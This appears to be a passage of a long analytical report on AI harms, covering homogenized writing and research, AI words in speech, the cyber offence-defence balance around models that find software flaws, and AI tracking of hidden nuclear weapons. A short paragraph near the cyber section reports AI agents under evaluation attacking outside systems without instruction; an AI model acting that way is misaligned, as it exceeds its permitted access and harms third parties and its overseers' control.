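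Similar results have appeared outside writing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The feedback improved their play, but their openings became more alike.

### Whether different models offer different ideas

Writers might avoid the problem by using different models, but only if the models produced different ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, the models appeared to give mainly two answers, that time is a river and that time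 is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Among those answers, 90% of the metaphors about time used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used many different, rarer comparisons, so the models had one very common answer rather than two. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

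Their main objection is that 0.8 looks very high because it is compared with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is typically about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas are different. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs have a typical similarity of about 0.7, and that between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

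People may repeat themselves too, as they have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but abandoned them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared people with models on standard creativity tests and found that answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people. This is better evidence that switching models won't restore the variety, at least on such tests.

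Rewording the request may help a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, for example, the embeddings spread out more and the most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

Studies of models also can't show how alike people's work becomes when they use AI for part of it. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. But few people who ask for suggestions hand in the model's text unchanged. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) criticizes most of the studies it reviews for comparing purely human text with purely AI text.

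### Research topics and research prose

The largest study of homogenization is about what scientists work on. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, in data that now run from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75%.

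Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by drawing batches of papers and measuring the diameter of the space that each batch's embeddings covered. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the range was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on one another's work.

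Hao and colleagues think the main reason is the availability of data. AI works best where data is plentiful, so it draws researchers towards topics that already have large datasets and away from those that don't. They found almost no link with how popular or well funded a topic was beforehand.

This doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, and the AI papers could cover a narrower range of topics even if the range across all papers stayed the same. AI papers also describe similar methods in similar words, which might make their embeddings more similar even when their subjects differ. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data come from the years before chatbots, when using AI usually meant training a program to find patterns in measurements.

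*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, which seems to conflict with the finding that research is growing more alike. Both results could be true. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories also became more similar to each other even as raters judged them more novel.

The evidence on how researchers write is also mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined all 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. The papers' vocabulary became more varied, although it should have narrowed if AI had made their prose more uniform. The amount of phrasing that papers shared did rise, but the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had reversed by 2026. The use of words typical of AI peaked around 2024 and then declined.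 The study covered one conference in one field and measured wording rather than ideas, but it is a clear counterexample to the claim that AI makes all academic writing more uniform.

Even so, some differences between authors may be fading. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that researchers' native languages have left weaker traces in their English abstracts since language models came into use. When a model rewrote the abstracts, the traces weakened much further. That second result is an upper limit on the effect in practice, because many researchers don't use AI to write and others use it for only a few sentences. It is debatable whether losing these traces is a harm, since some authors may welcome it.

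### Suggestions that leave the decision with a person

Doshi and Hauser's experiment is close to a removal test. The people who wrote alone delegated nothing to AI, although GPT-4 existed and many of them had probably heard of it. Their stories were more varied than those of the writers who used AI, so the extra similarity depended on that use.

That use was delegation in the broad sense, because the writers handed over the task of thinking up a starting idea. The four-way scheme uses that sense, so it already includes this harm. The use was not delegation in the narrow sense, because the writers decided whether to ask for an idea, what to keep and how to write every sentence.

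Although the writers made the decisions themselves, their stories were about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than those of people who worked alone. At the other extreme, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) studies writing in which AI systems do most of the work and a person contributes at one stage. This would usually count as delegation in both senses. Between these extremes, it can be hard to say when a writer who accepts more and more suggestions has also handed over the decisions.

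Research is less straightforward, because a biologist who has AI analyse protein data delegates the analysis but still chooses to study proteins. If all scientists went back to doing their own analysis, topics with a lot of data would lose the advantage that AI gives them, and much of the crowding should disappear. Some might remain, because a scientist can choose a topic in the hope of using AI on it later, much as the insurer stopped hiring before it had any software. Hao and colleagues couldn't detect this because they identified only papers in which somebody had already used AI.

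### AI's favourite words in human speech

People can also come to sound like AI without having it write anything for them. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more often than people did. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of language models had become more common in both abstracts and talks at machine learning conferences. But a speaker can read out a script that a chatbot wrote, so these words in a talk may show only that the speaker used AI.

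Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore looked for unscripted speech. Their data, since extended to April 2026, cover 737,083 hours of podcasts, selected with a program trained to recognise spontaneous conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

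Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the increase was statistically clear for only 13 of them.

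Yakura and colleagues also tested whether talking to a chatbot can change how people speak. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used a particular word for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The players then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

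Neither study shows that AI's words have reached people who don't use it. The podcasts don't show which speakers had used ChatGPT, and everyone in the experiment had just talked to a chatbot. Yakura and colleagues' evidence for this spread is a simulation, in which a word passes from one very well-connected source to people who have no contact with that source. This probably happens sometimes, since people learn most of their words from each other, but nobody has yet measured how often.

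Picking up a word is harmless in itself. It would matter more if people also picked up arguments and assumptions, a possibility that Yakura and colleagues raise but did not test. If one of the three judges never uses the AI model but hears its reasoning every day from two colleagues who do, that judge may start to make the model's mistakes too, and the court would then lose its last independent opinion.

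Such a judge has delegated nothing, and neither has a podcast guest who learns "delve" from a friend. But the friend learned the word from text that somebody had AI write, and it would not have spread if nobody had ever done so. This harm therefore depends on other people's delegation, as the pedestrian's death in the Uber crash did. If people stopped having AI write for them now, that would not reverse the harm straight away, because people would keep the habits they had already formed.

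One part of the change might not depend on anyone's use of AI. After mid-2024 "delve" became less common, and by early 2026 its use was below the level estimated for a world without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. Later versions of ChatGPT use the word less, which may explain why the rise ended but less easily explains why use fell below that estimate. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people avoid the word because it has become known as a sign of AI. If so, they might go on avoiding it even if everyone stopped using AI, as long as listeners could still suspect them of using it. Most speakers lose nothing by dropping one word, but someone who learned formal English as a second language may have to give up many more to avoid sounding like a chatbot.

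## Cyber attack and defence when both sides could use AI

A hospital may spend money protecting its computers against AI-assisted attacks that never come. If an attack does come, the attackers may get in through a flaw that AI found. Only the break-in requires somebody to have delegated work to AI, but the size of both harms depends on whether AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

### Why attackers can gain first and defenders later

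The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance changes when both sides put in more resources. One of their examples is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users don't. Both sides search for flaws, and the defender repairs any it finds, so a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it.

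Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other side. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that this happens for at least one flaw is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws that only the attacker holds | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
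|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search badly, they rarely find the same flaws, so better searching by both mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. When both search extremely well, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. Larger armies at first help the attacker break through weak points in the line, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line.

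How soon the defender benefits depends on how many flaws the attacker needs. The average number of flaws that only the attacker knows about starts to fall once each side finds more than half of all flaws. But if a single flaw is enough to do the damage, the defender is hardly any safer when each side finds 90% of them. Even when each side finds 99%, the risk is the same as when each finds only 1%.

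Some scholars think that states are more likely to strike first when attacking is easy, but Garfinkel and Dafoe note that others dispute this. The offense-defense balance can also differ from one kind of attack to another. Rebecca Slayton argues, in a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, that discussing the balance makes sense only for specific operations between specific adversaries. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term has several meanings, including how much each side spends and how much damage an attack does.

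### Overlap, repairs and unequal access

If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find more of the same flaws. Suppose each side finds 1% of the flaws, but half the flaws are ones that both sides find or both miss. The chance that the attacker holds a flaw the defender missed then falls from 63% to 39%. Overlap between AI models made the court of three judges less accurate, but here it would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might well overlap more than human searchers do, so they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

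There are signs of such overlap. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on AI's record in finding and fixing software flaws, cites an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. This is only one case, and somebody tried to exploit the flaw before the agreed disclosure date. Overlap helps defenders only if they repair a flaw before attackers use it.

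Slow repairs could cancel the defender's later advantage. If each side finds 99.9% of the flaws but the defender repairs only 90% of those it finds, the attacker has about ten usable flaws on average, instead of 0.1. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repairs as a queue. Faster discovery lengthens the queue, overloaded staff get worse at choosing what to fix first, and the backlog leaves systems exposed. Developers also keep adding new flaws, so even a defender who has found nearly all the existing ones has to keep searching.

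The result also assumes that both sides improve equally. If the defender finds 90 of 100 flaws and the attacker finds only 1, there is a 10% chance that the defender missed the one the attacker found. If the attacker finds 90 and the defender only 1, the attacker has about 89 flaws that the defender missed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps companies only if they invest in defence.

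But defenders don't have to rely on finding every flaw. If one attack in 100 gets past a safeguard, 100 out of 10,000 attacks would succeed. A second, independent safeguard of the same quality would stop all but one of those on average, offsetting a hundredfold increase in attacks. Real safeguards often share weaknesses, which makes the gain smaller, but an organisation can still limit the damage this way even if attackers are better at searching its software for flaws.

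### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

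The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, the model also completed a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts in May, according to Kumail Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

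These tests were easier than many real attacks would be. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that the tests couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model's results kept improving as AISI gave it more computing power. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them.

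Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free use. This was meant to give defenders a head start, which in the example means raising the defender's chance of finding a flaw while the attacker's stays low.

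The head start was short. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, had substantially exceeded AISI's estimate that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, followed in August. Lbath and colleagues report that in a comparison by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. They conclude that restricting the best models delays the spread of these abilities by only months. In October, Anthropic widened access to its most capable models for security professionals who pass its checks.

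### Governments, banks and maintainers without access

Most organisations had to respond to Mythos Preview without being able to use it. AISI advised them to install security updates regularly, control who can use their systems, configure those systems securely and keep thorough logs. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote to the *Financial Times* in April about how defenders could keep their advantage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which cites the letter, warns that price, poor infrastructure or another government's export controls could leave a whole country's defenders without the AI that its adversaries use.

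Some banks had access to Mythos Preview and others did not. One bank with access used it to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). A bank without access could follow AISI's advice and check its own software with weaker models that were already on sale. Anthropic says many organisations checked their own code this way. Within three weeks after a scanning tool launched for business customers, its users had fixed more than 2,100 flaws with a generally available model.

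People who find a software flaw normally wait a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing the details, so that the maintainers, the people who look after the software, can repair it. This works best if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

### AI-written reports at the curl project

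The burden on maintainers is especially clear at curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. No company owns it. Support contracts pay for its founder, Daniel Stenberg, to work on it full time alongside a small team.

At first, the problem was false reports. curl had paid people for finding security flaws since 2019, and by 2025 many were sending in AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Only about 5% of that year's reports were correct, according to Lbath and colleagues. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the payments would stop on 31 January. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes his complaint that the false reports took "a serious mental toll".

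The invented reports had practically disappeared by spring, as Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop*, but the accurate ones that replaced them were harder to deal with. In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. Somebody had to check each claim, judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and explain it to users. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on this, and his wife was worried about his hours.

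Stenberg had also accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but weeks passed and he never received it. Someone else eventually scanned curl for him. The model listed five "confirmed" flaws, but curl's team accepted only one, which was minor. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so there may have been fewer flaws left to find.

curl then stopped accepting security reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with support contracts, according to ThreatCluster's *Curl Project Pauses Bug Reports Amid AI Submission Overload* (2026). In October, it brought a release forward to repair a serious flaw and 21 lesser ones, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Later that month, it began handling all but the most serious reports in public, so that more people could help. Stenberg acknowledged that this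 gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, but he saw no way to avoid it.

In early November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 more reports at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as security flaws and treated 36 as ordinary bugs. Three described no bug, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The team had asked for the scan, and even the ordinary bugs were worth fixing, though no user had ever run into most of them. But the same service had found October's serious flaw, one of the worst in curl for a long time, and a project that ignored AI-written reports would miss flaws like that one.

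### Whether defenders are gaining

The best evidence that defenders are gaining comes from companies that search their own software. In its May update, Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with the AI model Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model.

Public records offer similar evidence. Lbath and colleagues counted new entries in the CVE list, the main public register of software flaws. They found 39,638 from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Entries that companies and projects made for their own software grew by a factor of 2.8, while those from outsiders such as independent researchers grew by a factor of 1.6. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that the owners of code have gained most from AI so far. But few entries name the tool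 that found the flaw, so the records don't show how much of the increase AI caused.

Attacks don't seem to have sped up. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that the American government lists as having been used in attacks. Among those listed within 90 days of their CVE entry, the median delay from entry to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Mandiant, a security company, reports that the average time between a fix and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, but most of that fall came before AI was finding flaws in real software. Attackers have used AI in some known incidents, though no source yet gives a figure for the share of break-ins that involved it.

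Repairs are the weak point in defence. In May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to free software projects, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Many of those reports were recent, but by November maintainers had still fixed only 25% of the flaws that Anthropic reported after an outside firm had checked them, and 5% of those it sent directly. Large batches of reports have had low repair rates before. An older automated program that didn't use language models had 26% of its reports fixed within 90 days. But when there are more reports, the same repair rate leaves more known flaws unrepaired.

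Some security specialists are sceptical of Anthropic's numbers. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details. Garrity (2026), who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, compared Anthropic's claims with its public list in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of 26,153 findings, 202 were marked as fixed on the list and 421 on Anthropic's dashboard. Among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer, so the low number of repairs mostly reflects slow checking and reporting.

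Defenders also don't seem close to finding every flaw. The number of new CVE entries was still rising in October 2026. Where the age of the code is known, reports of serious flaws at least ten years old were six to 11 times as frequent as in 2025. Each repair makes the software safer, but people are still finding old flaws, which suggests that many remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that defensive uses of AI can also speed up offensive ones, and may shift the balance unpredictably.

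The evidence so far suggests that companies with the staff to repair their own software are gaining, while projects that depend on a few overworked maintainers may not be. The steady pace of attacks is reassuring but hard to interpret. Lbath and colleagues point out that defenders may be coping with more flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways the records capture.

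Some of the best protection works however good attackers are at searching for flaws, because it keeps those flaws out of the software. Lbath and colleagues found the strongest evidence for an older measure of this kind, writing software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. On Google's Android system, such errors fell from 76% of security flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025.

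### Applying the removal test to cyber security

Suppose a small bank spends 50,000 a year on security. It would spend 30,000 of that to protect itself from human attackers alone, and it added the other 20,000 after reading about Mythos Preview. If everyone took back what they had handed over to AI, the bank would still spend the extra 20,000, because an attacker could start using AI tomorrow. If AI couldn't find software flaws, the bank would save that money. The extra cost is therefore harm from availability, like the searches at the chess club. Better security also stops some human attackers, so the bank loses less than 20,000 overall.

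Uncertainty about whether AI has been used matters less for these precautions than for doubts about recordings. Even if the bank knew that no attacker was using AI today, it would still need its defences ready before one started.

If the bank spends the 20,000 to have AI scan its software, its precaution is a form of delegation. If all delegation stopped, the bank would have to end the scans, but the threat would remain, so it would probably spend the money on other protection. It might even spend more, since people search more slowly than AI.

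Losses from AI-assisted attacks fail the test for harm without delegation, because the attacker delegated the work to AI. Without that delegation, a bank would lose money only in attacks that people could have carried out themselves, and those losses are not AI harms. The bank may have delegated nothing, but a harm can involve delegation by someone other than the victim, as it did when Uber's self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

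Most of the burden on curl also depends on delegation. Stenberg says AI was involved in all of the hundreds of reports curl received over a few months. If the people sending them went back to searching by hand, they would find fewer flaws and send fewer reports, but curl's users would also lose some of the repairs.

An incident in July 2026 is harder to classify. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked several outside systems without being told to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The removal test leaves development and testing in place, so read literally, it would not remove this harm. But the test makes that exception only to preserve people's knowledge of what AI can do, and this harm came from the evaluation itself. The attack would not have happened if OpenAI had not given the agents a task, so the harm involves delegation in the broad sense.

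## Nuclear deterrence when hidden weapons might be found

A nuclear-armed state that thinks AI could reveal where its weapons are may put its forces on higher alert, build more warheads or, in a crisis, strike first. It could do all this without giving any AI system control of a weapon, and even if no AI system has found anything. By contrast, a bank that pays for protection against AI-assisted attacks loses only money if the attacks never come.

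### Why states hide nuclear weapons

States deter a nuclear attack mainly by threatening to retaliate. A state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being hit first, called second-strike capability, depends less on how many weapons it has than on how many would survive. Fifty warheads on a submarine that the enemy can't find may deter an attack far better than a thousand at one base that the enemy can destroy.

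A state can protect its weapons by hardening them, for instance in reinforced underground silos, or by concealing them. *AI and ISR*, an essay on AI and military intelligence, calls concealment the cheaper method, since nobody needs to harden a weapon that the enemy can't find. In the RAND Corporation report *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) explain that more accurate missiles made silos vulnerable, so the major powers also put weapons on submarines and mobile launchers.

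Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described how this differs between countries in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also drive nuclear missiles around on trucks, which America does not do because the public would object. China may depend on its trucks more than Russia does. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China's missile submarines are so noisy that they would probably not survive a war. A technology that found trucks but not submarines would therefore greatly alarm China but not Britain.

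### How the fear of losing them could start a war

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used nuclear deterrence as their main example of how AI could change people's incentives. AI might collect and process data well enough for some states to track and destroy missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe. States that feared this would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if they only wanted to defend themselves. The fighting might involve no AI system, but AI would still have made the war more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is.

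Suppose two rival states are in a crisis and neither wants a war. If neither strikes, neither loses anything. A state loses 100 if its rival strikes first. If it strikes first itself, it still loses 95, because the rival retaliates with its hidden weapons. When a state thinks its rival will strike with probability *q*, its expected loss from waiting is 100 × *q*. It therefore strikes only if *q* is above 0.95, so it has to be almost certain of an attack.

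Now suppose the state believes that AI tracking would let it destroy most of the hidden weapons before the rival could use them. It would then expect to lose only 30 by striking first, and the threshold would fall to 0.30.

This change could lead a state to strike on a false alarm. Suppose the state thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival is about to strike, and then its intelligence service reports that an attack is coming. The service sends such a report in 90% of cases when an attack is coming and in 1% of cases when none is. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack is now 48%. The state waits if its threshold is 0.95 but strikes if its threshold is 0.30, even though more than half of such reports are false. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as nuclear powers move towards hair-trigger alert, they have to take more ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

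The rival can reason the same way. If it learns that the state has received such a report, it has grounds to expect an attack and so a reason to strike first.

### What the crisis example leaves out

Real leaders can do more than strike or wait. They can negotiate, send their launchers into the forest or order their forces to fire as soon as radar detects incoming missiles. Some of these steps are safer than striking, but a rival may mistake them for preparations to strike.

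Leaders may also refuse to start a nuclear war whatever the odds. A loss of 30 could still mean several destroyed cities. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, notes that optimists about deterrence expect even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly. If they are right, few leaders would think that tracking had reduced the loss from striking to 30.

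The example also assumes that the state is sure the tracking works. If the state thought the tracking had only a 50% chance of working, its average loss from striking first would be 62.5 and the threshold would be 0.625. So even a tracking system that the state doubted would lower the threshold considerably.

Tracking gives the state whose weapons are at risk a new reason to strike first too, because an attack might now disarm it as well as devastate it. If it counts that as a loss of 125 instead of 100, and would still lose 95 by striking first, its threshold for striking first falls from 0.95 to 0.76. It also has more reason to expect an attack, since it knows that its rival would now lose less by attacking. Strategists call this pressure "use it or lose it".

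### Why belief is enough

The threatened state's threshold depends on what it believes about its rival's tracking, so even a false belief that the rival can track its weapons would lower the threshold to 0.76. Geist and Lohn drew a similar conclusion from three workshops that RAND held with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. They wrote that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does.

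*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains that states might misjudge how well hidden weapons can be tracked because people often overrate a technology when it is new and later underrate it. A state that overrated its own tracking might attack, believing the enemy couldn't respond, while one that overrated its rival's tracking might give its commanders orders to fire at the first warning.

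Russia may already have reacted in this way. Around 2000, it planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. It later began building a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, and Geist and Lohn think it did so partly because it feared for its mobile missiles. Silos are easy targets, so Russia might have to launch the Sarmat before an incoming attack landed, with little time to check whether the attack was real. But Russian planners also worry about American missile defences and precision weapons, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to AI.

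A state could also benefit from being able to find a rival's weapons even if it never attacks. Geist and Lohn point out that a rival that fears this ability may make concessions before any confrontation. The bookkeeper's firm gained in the same way from software it did not use. Unlike the firm, though, a state could start a war by misjudging how its rival would react.

The threatened state can build more weapons so that more would survive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicts arms races for this reason, and reports that America, China and Russia were all sharply increasing spending on finding each other's mobile missiles.

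### Finding mobile launchers

The current debate goes back to *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017). A counterforce attack targets an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Lieber and Press argued that accurate missiles had made hardening less useful and that better remote sensing had made concealment less useful. They advised America to improve its counterforce weapons and not to reduce its arsenal. Snyder and Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical grounds for thinking American submarines were at risk.

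Geist and Lohn's report is mainly about AI, but its most detailed evidence concerns trucks that launch missiles. An attacker who finds a truck may still fail to destroy it, because it can drive away while the attacker's missile is in the air. In a RAND model, destroying one launcher with high confidence takes three 475-kiloton warheads from a submarine missile with a flight time of ten minutes, or five 100-kiloton warheads. An attack on 100 launchers would therefore use 300 of the larger warheads or 500 of the smaller ones, even if the attacker knew where every launcher was at the start. With cruise missiles launched from nearby, one or two warheads could destroy a launcher, and with a flight time of a few minutes even a conventional bomb might be enough.

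An attacker would thus have to station its weapons close to the launchers, where the other side could see them. That would be frightening in a crisis, but it also means states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away and verify this without inspecting anyone's software.

Specialists at the workshops disagreed about whether AI could track the launchers. One group, mostly nuclear experts, thought it could. Another, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought a state could always fool the system, since small changes to an image can make an AI model misidentify its contents. A state that was confident it could do this would have less to fear. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* takes the threat from drones more seriously, because drones could watch launchers continuously while AI combined their pictures with other intelligence almost in real time.

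### Searching the ocean

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide, among the ways advanced AI might upset the nuclear balance. A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggested that the oceans might become transparent by the 2030s. In Winter-Levy's account, AI would combine faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's magnetic effect, and satellite radar that picks up traces of a wake. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors.

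He doubts it would work. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software can only partly solve this problem. A sensor network may have to classify millions of sounds an hour as submarine or noise. At a million sounds an hour, mistaking noise for a submarine once in 10,000 times causes 100 false alarms an hour. Operators can make the network less sensitive, but then it misses more of the quietest submarines. A better algorithm eases this trade-off but doesn't remove it, and Stefanick expects submarines to become quieter faster than algorithms improve.

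Submarines also move, so even if the searcher has a perfect sensor, a submarine can slip into water that has already been searched. If the searcher moves at random and covers an area equal to the whole region, the chance of finding a given submarine is about 63%. Covering three times that area raises the chance to about 95%, but no amount of random searching brings it to 100%.

Much of the same technology can protect submarines. Russia and China keep theirs fairly close to home, where they can install sensors, lay mines and send ships and aircraft after any intruder. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. He is also less sure than CSIS that China's submarines are easy to find, citing a retired American naval intelligence officer who testified in 2018 that America could not count on finding them when a crisis began.

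The most recent assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), goes further. Sanchez reviewed the technologies most often mentioned in this debate and concluded that only one would make submarines easier to detect. That is using AI to process the signals from passive sonar, which listens for sounds without emitting any. Sanchez expects gradual improvement rather than a breakthrough, and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. According to Sanchez's earlier summary of this research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, quantum sensors don't address the limits that searchers currently face, and finding submarines from space or with lasers would take advances far beyond what seems plausible.

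Ocean warming may be making submarines harder to find. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound travels through warming water in the North Atlantic and the western Pacific, and found that in most areas listeners will have to be closer to a submarine to detect it.

These assessments rely on public evidence, but navies keep their best results secret. Horowitz (2026) called his conclusions tentative for this reason in testimony about China's undersea programmes, including one called Transparent Oceans. The public evidence favours Stefanick and Sanchez, but that may not reassure a government that fears for its submarines, because it has to consider what a rival might have discovered and not published.

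### Finding every weapon at once

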